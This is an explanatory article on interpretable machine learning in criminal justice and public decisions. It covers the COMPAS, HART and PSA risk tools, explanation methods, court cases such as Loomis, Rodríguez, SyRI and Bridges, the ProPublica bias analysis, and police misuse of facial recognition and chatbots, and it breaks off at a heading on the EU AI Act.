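# Interpretable machine learning in policing and other high-stakes public decisions

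## Interpretable models, black boxes and explanations in policing and the courts

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies predictive models people can understand and ways of explaining those they cannot. A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past records by a computer or a statistician, that turns the facts of a new case into a forecast or a score. Police forces, courts and other public bodies use such models to help decide whom to stop, detain, release or investigate. Demand for understandable models is especially strong in these settings because an output that nobody can check may keep a person in jail.

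Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, sort the uses of AI in criminal justice into five groups. Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes are likely to occur, so that commanders can send patrols there. Risk assessment tools score a person's chance of, for example, being rearrested or missing a court date. Facial recognition systems compare an image with stored photographs and return likely matches. Crime-linking tools search case files for offences that the same people may have committed. Forensic software estimates, for instance, how strongly a sample containing several people's DNA points to one suspect. More recently, some police forces have also begun using language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to draft incident reports or summarise files.

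An officer can check a report drafted by a tool against the recording of the incident, and a detective can check a face match against an alibi. A risk score is harder to check because it concerns something that has not happened yet. Anyone who wants to question the score before the outcome is known has to ask how the tool arrived at it.

### Complexity and secrecy

A black box is a model whose workings its users cannot follow. According to Garrett and Rudin, this happens because designers either build something too complex for people to understand or conceal how it works. Some models are both complex and secret. A court order or contract clause can end secrecy, but publishing a model does little if it is too complex for anyone to follow. Three risk assessment tools show that complexity and secrecy do not always occur together.

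The workings of COMPAS are secret and may be quite simple. The American company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it in 1998, and agencies use it at several stages, from pretrial release to parole. The full version has 41 scales, according to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). Many describe a person's needs, such as housing or money, and the two main risk scales cover reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The software computes a raw score on each scale and ranks it against a "norm group" of other offenders to give a decile from 1 to 10. Typically 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A 4 means that about 60 per cent of the norm group look riskier than this person and 30 per cent look less risky. The decile is therefore a rank, not a probability. Because each agency picks its own norm group, the same answers could produce different deciles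 in two places.

The guide's equation for the violence score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, vocation and education, and history of noncompliance. It writes each weight as the letter *w* and gives no values. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, found that even the equation's form did not fit data from Florida. The equation implies that risk falls in a straight line with age, but the data indicated a curve. The company's representatives replied that the equation was an informal description for practitioners. They also described COMPAS as a logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Rudin and colleagues remark that, if that is right, the company's lawyers have worked hard to protect something very ordinary.

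Northpointe maintains that every agency using its instruments can see all the variables and the scoring logic. The people being scored cannot, which has led to litigation. Some details of COMPAS are nevertheless public. Assessors collect 137 variables, but the violence score depends on at most 26 of them. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the separate pretrial scale is based on a sample of 2,831 felony defendants from a single Michigan county.

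Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge to help custody officers forecast reoffending. The tool forecast whether a suspect would commit a new serious offence ("high"), a non-serious offence ("moderate") or no offence ("low") within two years. Suspects with a moderate forecast could enter Checkpoint, a programme that offered a way to avoid prosecution.

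HART was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of questions about the suspect that ends in one of the three forecasts. A computer builds each tree from a different random portion of the records, and the model's final forecast is the one that the most trees produce. UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* reported that HART had 509 trees and 34 input variables, 29 of them about prior offending and the rest including postcode, gender and age. The records covered about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) put the number of decision points at over 4.2 million, which is more than 8,000 per tree. Two of the paper's four authors worked directly on HART, and they acknowledged that even if the force published all of it, a reader would still need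 a huge amount of time to understand it.

Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources it took to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements, according to Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. Thompson also reports that in a pilot with suspects from 2016 and 2017, HART's forecasts were right 53.8 per cent of the time and those of custody officers 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials, a campaign group, gives a later end date in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, which counts 12,200 people and 22,265 assessments between 2016 and 2021. The group also likens 53.8 per cent to flipping a coin, which is a bit unfair because HART sorted people into three categories, not two.

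### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is simple and no longer secret. American courts use it shortly after an arrest, when a judge decides the terms on which a person may go home to await trial. *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which paid for the tool, describes a search through 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for the factors that best predicted trouble before trial. The researchers settled on nine, all about age, the current charge and criminal history.

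An assessor first looks up the nine factors, following strict rules in the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that supports courts that use the tool. Only adult records count, and the assessor does not use anything the person says in an interview. Age means age at the arrest, not at the alleged offence. A missed hearing counts only if the court took action over it, such as issuing a warrant.

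Software then turns the answers into points for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The points come from a public table in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He has an earlier charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. He has never served a sentence.

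| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Current violent offence and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
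| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court date, longer ago | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 on a scale of 6** | **5 on a scale of 6** | **No flag** |

The table has eleven rows for nine factors because two rows combine others. A second set of tables converts the point totals into scores. For example, three or four points for failure to appear give a score of 4, and seven or eight points for a new arrest give a score of 5. The violence total becomes a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at four points or more.

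The steps so far are the same across the country, but each jurisdiction writes its own grid, now usually called a Release Conditions Matrix, to match the two scores to a level of supervision. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* assigns his scores of 4 and 5 to Level 3, the highest, with a weekly check-in. In California, the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department places him on Level 2. Arizona's 2015 rule, in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *PSA Decision Making Framework* (2015), added the two scores, and his total of 9 would have led to the strictest recommendation available, "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended".

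None of the grids binds the judge, and they differ in which factors besides the scores affect a defendant's level. Under the Arizona rule, a violence flag or a charge from a list that included murder and robbery sent a defendant to the top level whatever the scores, and a charge from a second list raised the level by one. The City of New Orleans' *PSA DMF* adds a level for the violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises against such automatic increases and would leave these cases to the judge. The current model grid does not include detention because, as Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains, it applies only after a judge has decided to release someone.

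A man who asks why he must report every week therefore needs to know both how he got his score and why that score leads to weekly reporting. The points table, which reflects statistical patterns in old cases, shows how his score was calculated. Officials in his county chose how much supervision each score deserves, and understanding the model won't reveal their reasons.

The PSA was itself once partly secret. The Arizona instructions are headed "Confidential", and Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) mention in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the assessors' worksheet was also confidential until the funder published the factors. A defendant could not have done the arithmetic then, although it was as easy as it is now. *PSA Requirements* (2022), by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, now requires courts to print all nine factor results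 and the three scores in every report. It also forbids anyone to calculate the official scores by hand, to avoid errors.

### Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations

The PSA is an interpretable model, or "glass box", meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow how each input leads to the output. The finished model has to be simple, but the method that produces it can be complex. Rudin and colleagues give an example that came from an elaborate computer search: predict an arrest if the person is a man of 19 or 20, or is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. They use this rule to show that a reader can see what an interpretable model does and object to it, for instance to its treatment of young men. They do not recommend the rule itself.

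A person can follow a model without agreeing with it. The PSA table shows that a pending charge adds three points to the new-arrest total and a felony conviction only one. It gives no reason for these weights except that they fitted the records, and it does not make the tool accurate. Whether simple models predict as well as complex ones has to be tested with data.

When a model is a black box, analysts can instead use a second method to explain its output after the fact, which the technical literature calls a "post-hoc" explanation. They can change one input at a time and see how the forecast changes, or they can fit a small, readable model that imitates the large one. A local explanation accounts for one output. For HART, it could be a list of the facts that pushed one suspect into the "high" group. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, and for HART it could be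 a curve of the average forecast against age.

The PSA itself provides both kinds of explanation. The points table is the global explanation, and the shoplifter's column of points is the local one. That column is also a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input contributed to the output. Three of his seven points toward the new-arrest score come from the pending charge, two from his age, and one each from the conviction and the missed hearing. The table and column also provide counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to differ for the output to change. If he had been 23, he would have had five points instead of seven and a score of 4, and Boone County would have put him on Level 2, with two check-ins a month instead of one every week.

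For COMPAS or HART, someone would have to estimate all this, and the estimates could be wrong. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. If *f* is the black box and *g* the readable imitation, one common measure is the share of cases in which *g(x)* = *f(x)*. Suppose an imitation of HART agreed with it on 90 suspects in every 100. The other ten would receive an explanation of a forecast that HART never made, and they could not tell this from the explanation itself. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since an imitation can perfectly copy a model that forecasts badly. The dispute over the COMPAS equation is essentially about fidelity, because the company had given users a description of its model that did not match the model's behaviour.

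Forecasts can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person the tool flags as a risk who would not have done what it predicted, and a false negative is a person it does not flag who then does it. With HART, a suspect wrongly forecast as high risk lost the chance of Checkpoint and probably faced prosecution, while one wrongly forecast as low risk could go on to rob someone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, apply the same terms to judges' decisions. Demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it is a false positive, and releasing someone on a promise to return who is then rearrested is a false negative. They also explain that false positives are hard to count because, once the judge has demanded bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done without it.

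### Who needs to know what

At least five groups want explanations of a model for different purposes, so no single explanation will suit them all. All 4.2 million decision points of HART, for example, would be useful to a statistician but useless to a suspect in custody.

Officials need to know which factors a score already counts so that they can take account of the others. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a judge who learns that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme. She can weigh the programme on the same scale as his age and record if she sees how many points he received for each, but if she sees only a decile, she must either ignore the score or largely defer to it. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the habit of following a machine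 despite good evidence against its recommendation.

Officials are often helped most by a plain statement of what the tool leaves out. HART used only data from Durham's own systems, so a man with a long record in the next county could be rated low risk, and a custody officer who knew about this gap could check the national database. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research warns in its guide to the matrix that a person with no history who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA. A breakdown of an individual score would not show either limitation very clearly.

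A person affected by a decision first needs to know that a tool played a part in it. Fair Trials found it unclear whether Durham's suspects were ever told. The person also needs to know which facts went in, whether they are right, and what would follow if they were not. This information gives the person contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. Suppose the invented shoplifter missed last year's hearing because he was in jail in another county. The scoring manual excludes absences of that kind. Without that absence, he has two points for failure to appear and six for a new arrest, so his scores drop to 3 and 4 and he moves down to Level 2 in Boone County. He can make this argument without statistics, using only the sheet with his nine answers and the rule about missed hearings.

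His lawyer, or a judge who reviews the decision later, has to ask the wider question of whether this was the right tool and whether the officials used it properly. Rudin and colleagues mention that Broward County, Florida, used a COMPAS score meant for parole to make pretrial release decisions. A list of the main factors behind a defendant's score would not have exposed that. A reviewer needs to know which version and norm group the agency used and how, and on whom, the developers tested the tool, and may need someone to interpret the answers. Oswald and colleagues ask in ALGO-CARE, their checklist for police forces, whether the force can produce a data scientist to explain and justify the tool, much as it would call a forensic pathologist.

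Explanations of individual forecasts are of little use to auditors, who work with thousands of cases at a time and need the inputs, the forecasts and the later outcomes. The 2016 check of HART ran just under 15,000 custody events from 2013 through the model and compared the forecasts with what happened over the following two years. Overall accuracy was 62.8 per cent, down from the 68.5 per cent the developers had estimated from the original data. Among people who went on to commit serious offences, it was 52.7 per cent, down from 72.6. An explanation of one suspect's forecast could have been perfectly faithful to the model without revealing the drop in accuracy.

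Finally, the public has to judge whether a police force or court should use the tool at all. To do that, people need some idea of what the tool is for, how many people it affects, and which errors its makers preferred. ALGO-CARE includes a question about what justifies accepting more false positives in order to avoid false negatives. The extent of HART's use, including 3,292 assessments that rated someone as high risk, became public only after a freedom of information request. Durham had still not released the number of people it prosecuted following an assessment.

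## Court cases and failures behind the demand for transparency

Much of the demand for understandable models comes from a few disputes in which someone went to prison, lost a parole hearing or came under suspicion, partly because of a computer's output. Depending on the case, the authorities hid the formula, the data, the rules for using the tool, or the fact that anyone was using one.

### Due process and the duty to give reasons

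The leading case on secret risk scores is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included his COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Although the report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether anyone should go to prison, the prosecutor cited them at sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

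Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He could not check whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

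The court ruled against Loomis on every point. Earlier decisions had given defendants the right to read their presentence reports because they are best placed to correct them, and the court reasoned that Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. He had the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including one that gave him 12 earlier arrests, and he could dispute any answer that was wrong. But he had no way to show how much a wrong answer affected the scores. Because the method was secret, the two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the tool more accurate, without finding out which side was right.

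The state won, but the ruling limited how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must now include warnings about the tool's secret weights, its reliance on group data and the studies that raised questions about how it scores minority offenders. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

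It is hard to say whether the score harmed Loomis. The trial judge stated that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The higher court accepted this statement, although nobody can test it and the judge made it only after Loomis had challenged the sentence.

A common objection to demanding transparency from tools is that human judgment is opaque too. The Wisconsin justices made a similar point when they observed that questions about treatment and supervision had often been left to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". The usual reply is that the law already requires judges to give reasons. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning commits an error, which an appeal court can identify from the transcript. A defendant can also contest the stated reasons, though they may not be the real ones.

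Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wanted to extend this duty to the tool, so that a judge who considered a risk score would have to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. A judge would probably struggle to do this properly for a formula that nobody in the courtroom can describe. Abrahamson recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The justices had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool, which she called a mistake.

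### Finding errors

Unlike Loomis, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York, identified a mistake on his form. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reports that the parole board turned him down in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He then found that one of the answers behind the score was wrong, but he did not know how much weight it carried, so he could not explain how the error had affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. The board granted him parole the next year with the score unchanged, and he left prison in mid-May 2017, possibly much later than he would have if he had been able to prove his point.

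Rodríguez had tried to work out the weight himself. According to a later account by Wexler, quoted on the sociology website The Society Pages, Rodríguez compared his results with those of prisoners from similar backgrounds. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19, so he thought this one answer was "changing everything". He got further evidence when another prisoner went through a reassessment with a different answer to that question. Analysts use a similar method to explain a black box, changing one input and observing the output.

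*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) concludes from Rodríguez's case that showing people their inputs is not enough and that the scoring itself must be open. The case is an especially clear example of the gap in the Loomis ruling. With a public points table like the one for the PSA, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score in a few minutes. New York was slow to change. In Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023), the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the secrecy of the COMPAS version that the state's parole board used.

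The PSA is about as simple as a risk assessment tool can be, and its table is public, but people can still enter the wrong facts. WGBH's *Did a Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute to This San Francisco Man's Murder* (2017) recounts how a San Francisco judge followed a PSA recommendation in July 2017 and released a man arrested for gun possession and parole violations. According to ABC7 News, the form recorded that he had never served a sentence, although he had served three months. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had all met the staff who presented the scores. Ed French was murdered at Twin Peaks five days after the release, and Rudin and colleagues attribute the murder to the released man.

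Simplicity leaves fewer places for errors. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong and errors occur independently, a form with 137 answers has about a 75 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a form with nine has about a 9 per cent chance. Rudin and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they suggest that this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every COMPAS questionnaire. Many errors on the longer form would also leave the risk scores unchanged because, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. The violence score uses at most 26 of the items plus two ages, so the chance of an error in its inputs is at most about 25 per cent, still well above the 9 per cent for a nine-answer form.

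Vendors object that disclosure would let competitors copy their products. The developer of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA samples, has told American courts that releasing its code would cause irreparable harm. Wexler found that most judges had accepted this argument. Garrett and Rudin cite a Pennsylvania appeal court that refused a defendant's request for independent review of such software, reasoning that the company could not sell the software if it were available for free.

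Wexler proposes protective orders, which are court orders that let the other side inspect confidential material but forbid them to pass it on. Companies routinely use them in trade secret lawsuits. In one California case, the defence lawyer offered to sign one, but the court still refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code. The defendant, who says he is innocent, received a sentence of life without parole. Rudin and colleagues think it is reasonable to protect a company's investment, but they question whether courts need that investment, since academics will build risk models for free. A protective order is probably the easier reform to obtain, though it helps a defendant with a lawyer and an expert much more than a prisoner who faces a parole board alone.

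Garrett and Rudin report that doubts about the accuracy of New York City's own DNA software came to light after a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's office to disclose the source code. The program then went out of use. In 2019 another judge ruled that a court had been wrong to rely on it, citing estimates that its chance of reaching a wrong conclusion could exceed 50 per cent when a sample held DNA from four or more people.

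### Detecting discrimination

The best-known allegation that COMPAS discriminates came from ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom that had never seen its formula. ProPublica used public records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida. It kept the people scored before trial and matched them with their later criminal records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two of them. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, scored 8 after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter and then dropped them. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for a burglary.

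The figures for the whole county are stronger evidence than a pair of cases chosen for contrast. The table rearranges the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and checked each person's record for two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
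| Of these, scored medium or high (false positives) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, scored low (false negatives) | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica concentrated on the false positives and false negatives. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the accusation of bias. According to ProPublica's summary, the company argued that the test was unbiased because it was equally predictive for both groups. The last row of the table broadly supports this, since a medium or high score indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

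Both sides had their arithmetic right. The two standards conflict because 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *m* the false negative rate, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share *p*(1 − *m*) of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − *v*)/*v* people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the 1 − *p* who do not reoffend gives

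false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool flags 60 per cent of reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of those it flags go on to reoffend. In a group of 1,000 people where 500 reoffend, it correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 200, so the false positive rate is 200 out of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent. In a group of 1,000 where 400 reoffend, it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160, so the rate is 160 out of 600, or 27 per cent. Disclosing the formula would not remove this conflict, and someone would still have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

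The data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but had kept them if they had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and inflated the share of flagged people who reoffended. The mistake could not change the false positive rates, which concern only people who did not reoffend, and it barely changed the false negative rates. The disparity that ProPublica reported therefore remains after the correction. ProPublica's separate claim about how COMPAS treats race after accounting for age and criminal record is more doubtful, because it rests on assumptions about the hidden formula.

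An interpretable model could produce a similar disparity. Rudin and colleagues tried the rule "predict an arrest if the person is 24 or younger" on the Broward data. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, whose median age was 27, than for white defendants, whose median age was 33. COMPAS had a larger gap in the same direction. Because the rule uses only age, anyone can trace its disparity to the age difference between the two groups.

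ProPublica's work also lends some support to the view that tested accuracy matters more than understanding. If outcomes can show how often a tool is wrong and whom its errors hurt, perhaps nobody needs to see inside it. New York's highest court reasoned in roughly this way in 2022 when, as Garrett and Rudin report, it allowed evidence from proprietary DNA software because studies had found the software reliable, although the developer had taken part in many of them. They reply that nobody can assess whether such a tool is beneficial without knowing how it works. This goes too far, since ProPublica measured the error rates of COMPAS from scores and arrest records alone. But such testing requires an independent analyst and data that agencies often do not publish. It also yields averages, which would not have helped Rodríguez.

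### Public legitimacy

European courts have instead asked whether the public can learn enough about a system from the law before the state uses it. The Dutch government's SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) combined data that different agencies held about residents to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Officials scored people and labelled those with the highest scores "worth investigating", according to Leiden University's *Risk Profiling Act SyRI off the table* (2020). The agency responsible then received each labelled person's data and score, and could search its records, visit the home or call a hearing to prepare sanctions.

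The Hague District Court ruled in 2020 that the SyRI legislation, which did not describe the risk model, violated the right to private and family life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The court reviewed the legislation itself, so its ruling did not depend on a mistaken investigation of any one person. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains that the court accepted fraud detection as a "pressing social need" but found no fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. A University of Antwerp summary adds that the court wanted the law to give citizens verifiable insight into the model and its risk factors, because machine-learning models carry a serious risk of discrimination.

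Disclosing how a model works seems most likely to help offenders when the model is used to detect fraud. If a benefits office announced that it investigates people who claim to live alone but use a lot of water, some of them would use less water. The seriousness of this problem depends on whether people can change the inputs. Defendants cannot lower a COMPAS score by changing their age or past arrests, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that the risk scores depend largely on such fixed facts. Interview answers are easier to manipulate. An agency could reasonably keep an exact fraud threshold from the public while showing it to a court or an independent auditor, and could still publish the types of data it uses and its error rates. The risk of manipulation justifies withholding some details, but not a law that omits any description of the model.

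Facial recognition raised similar questions in Britain. South Wales Police piloted a system that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and deleted the images that did not match. It scanned Ed Bridges while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade (New Law Journal, 2020). Bridges challenged the force with the help of Liberty, a civil rights group. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three of five grounds (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020).

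The Court of Appeal considered the use of facial recognition proportionate overall but held that officers had too much freedom to decide where to use it and whom to look for, according to Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition R (Bridges) v CC South Wales*. It also found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had breached its duty as a public body to consider equality, as Tomlinson (2020) reports in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*. By the Court of Appeal's account, a lower court had found no breach of the equality duty, partly because nobody had produced firm evidence that the software discriminated. Since the appeal, a police force has to satisfy itself that its software is not biased, rather than wait for a claimant to prove that it is.

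The Bridges and Dutch cases rest on the idea that the state needs public consent to monitor people, and people cannot consent to something they know nothing about. Neither Bridges nor the Dutch claimants had to show that a model had made a mistake about them. A more recent British example is less well documented. In *Police use of AI*, published by Liberty, Cardoso (2026) writes that Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police put data on more than 90 per cent of the city's population into a database for building models. The data included records on mental health and free school meals, and some of the models gave risk scores to children as well as adults. The authorities shut down two of the models after years of use because the scores were inaccurate. A police ethics committee had warned in 2016 that the public must know about such work, but Cardoso reports that nobody told the people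 of Bristol.

### Accountability for careless use

In several recent cases, the model gave a wrong or slanted answer and a police officer passed it on without checking. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee in July 2025. A facial recognition program had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, but she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The software's manufacturer had said that officers must corroborate a match independently, but it is unclear how much corroboration anyone did. The police admitted "a few errors" and changed their policy on AI. A phone call to ask Lipps where she had been would have been much more useful than an explanation of why the program had chosen her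 face.

In 2025 West Midlands Police banned supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. According to Cardoso, the force relied on false intelligence that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had generated and that officers had not properly checked. An inquiry by Parliament's Home Affairs Committee found that the ban had done "serious damage to trust" in the police. Cardoso leaves open whether the ban might have been justified on other grounds.

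In the second case, a detective in Derbyshire allegedly gave a chatbot biased instructions while preparing evidence in rape cases. Cardoso writes that he told it to make victims' impact statements as powerful as possible and to write briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges. When she published her article in July 2026, the allegations were unresolved and several rape convictions were under review. These accounts come from an interested party, since Liberty campaigns for stricter regulation of police technology.

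Language models are black boxes by any definition, but their complexity was not the main problem in either case. A commander who reads an intelligence report needs to know that a chatbot wrote part of it and what sources support it. A prosecutor or defence lawyer would want to read the detective's instructions to the chatbot, which are in plain English. Keeping such records makes it possible to establish who was responsible. Cardoso argues that an AI system cannot be held accountable for an error, so people must be able to find out who made the decision and how.

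### What an interpretable model could have prevented

These failures have different causes, and several of them have more than one.

| Case | Main cause | Would a simple, published model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Secrecy; use at sentencing, for which the tool was not designed | Partly: he could have checked the weights, but the judge might have passed the same sentence |
| Rodríguez | Wrong data, then secrecy | Yes: he could have shown what the error did |
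| San Francisco release | Wrong data | No: the model was already simple |
| Broward County error rates | Different reoffending rates; choice of fairness standard | No, though the cause would have been easier to see |
| New York DNA software | Secrecy that concealed doubts about accuracy | Disclosure of the code was enough |
| SyRI | Secrecy | Partly: the privacy intrusion would have remained |
| Bridges | Vague rules; no adequate check for bias | No |
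| Lipps | Careless use | No |
| West Midlands Police | False output; careless use | No: officers had to check the facts |
| Derbyshire detective | Biased instructions, allegedly | No |

These cases support disclosure, independent testing and checking of facts more strongly than they support simple models. Complexity made some of the failures worse, because a long questionnaire has room for more errors and nobody can trace how a chatbot arrives at a false statement, but it was not the main cause of any of them. Rodríguez is the only person in these cases who clearly needed a formula he could follow.

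Sometimes the problem is the rule that turns a score into a decision. ProPublica reports that a Louisiana law lets a risk score called TIGER bar thousands of prisoners from parole, and that the score does not take into account anything they have done to rehabilitate themselves. A prisoner could therefore understand the score fully and still be unable to change it.

These cases cannot show how often the tools fail. People hear about a case because something went wrong, somebody noticed, and a lawyer or journalist took an interest. Rodríguez spotted the error on his form only after the board had refused him parole. A prisoner who never checks his form against the facts will not appear in any newspaper, so errors look rarer than they are. Newspapers also won't report on a defendant whom a judge released because a low score corrected an unfair first impression, and that omission makes the tools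 look worse than they are.

Vagle writes that wrongful arrests involving AI occur with "unnerving frequency" and cites several, but the number of arrests means little without the number of searches. Cardoso mentions a map of more than 70 AI tools in use by police in England and Wales, but the map doesn't show how many decisions they affect. ProPublica, by contrast, did not select cases because something had gone wrong. Its error rates cover 7,214 of the 11,757 people whom the county scored before trial over two years, mostly those with at least two years of follow-up, so they support estimates for COMPAS in that county. Finding out how often COMPAS forms contain wrong answers would require checking a random sample of forms against the original records. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases for mistakes in its own matching of scores to criminal records and found them in 3.75 per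 cent.

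## What laws and official standards require to be explained

Laws on these tools require two different things of authorities, disclosure and explanation. Disclosure means revealing that an authority uses a tool and describing it in general terms. Explanation means telling one person how the tool's output contributed to the decision about them. For the invented shoplifter, a page about the PSA on the county's website would be disclosure. Showing him his own column of points and the grid that turned his scores into weekly reporting would be explanation. An authority can fully meet a duty of disclosure and still leave a prisoner like Rodríguez unable to show how an error affected his score.

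### The European Union's AI Act

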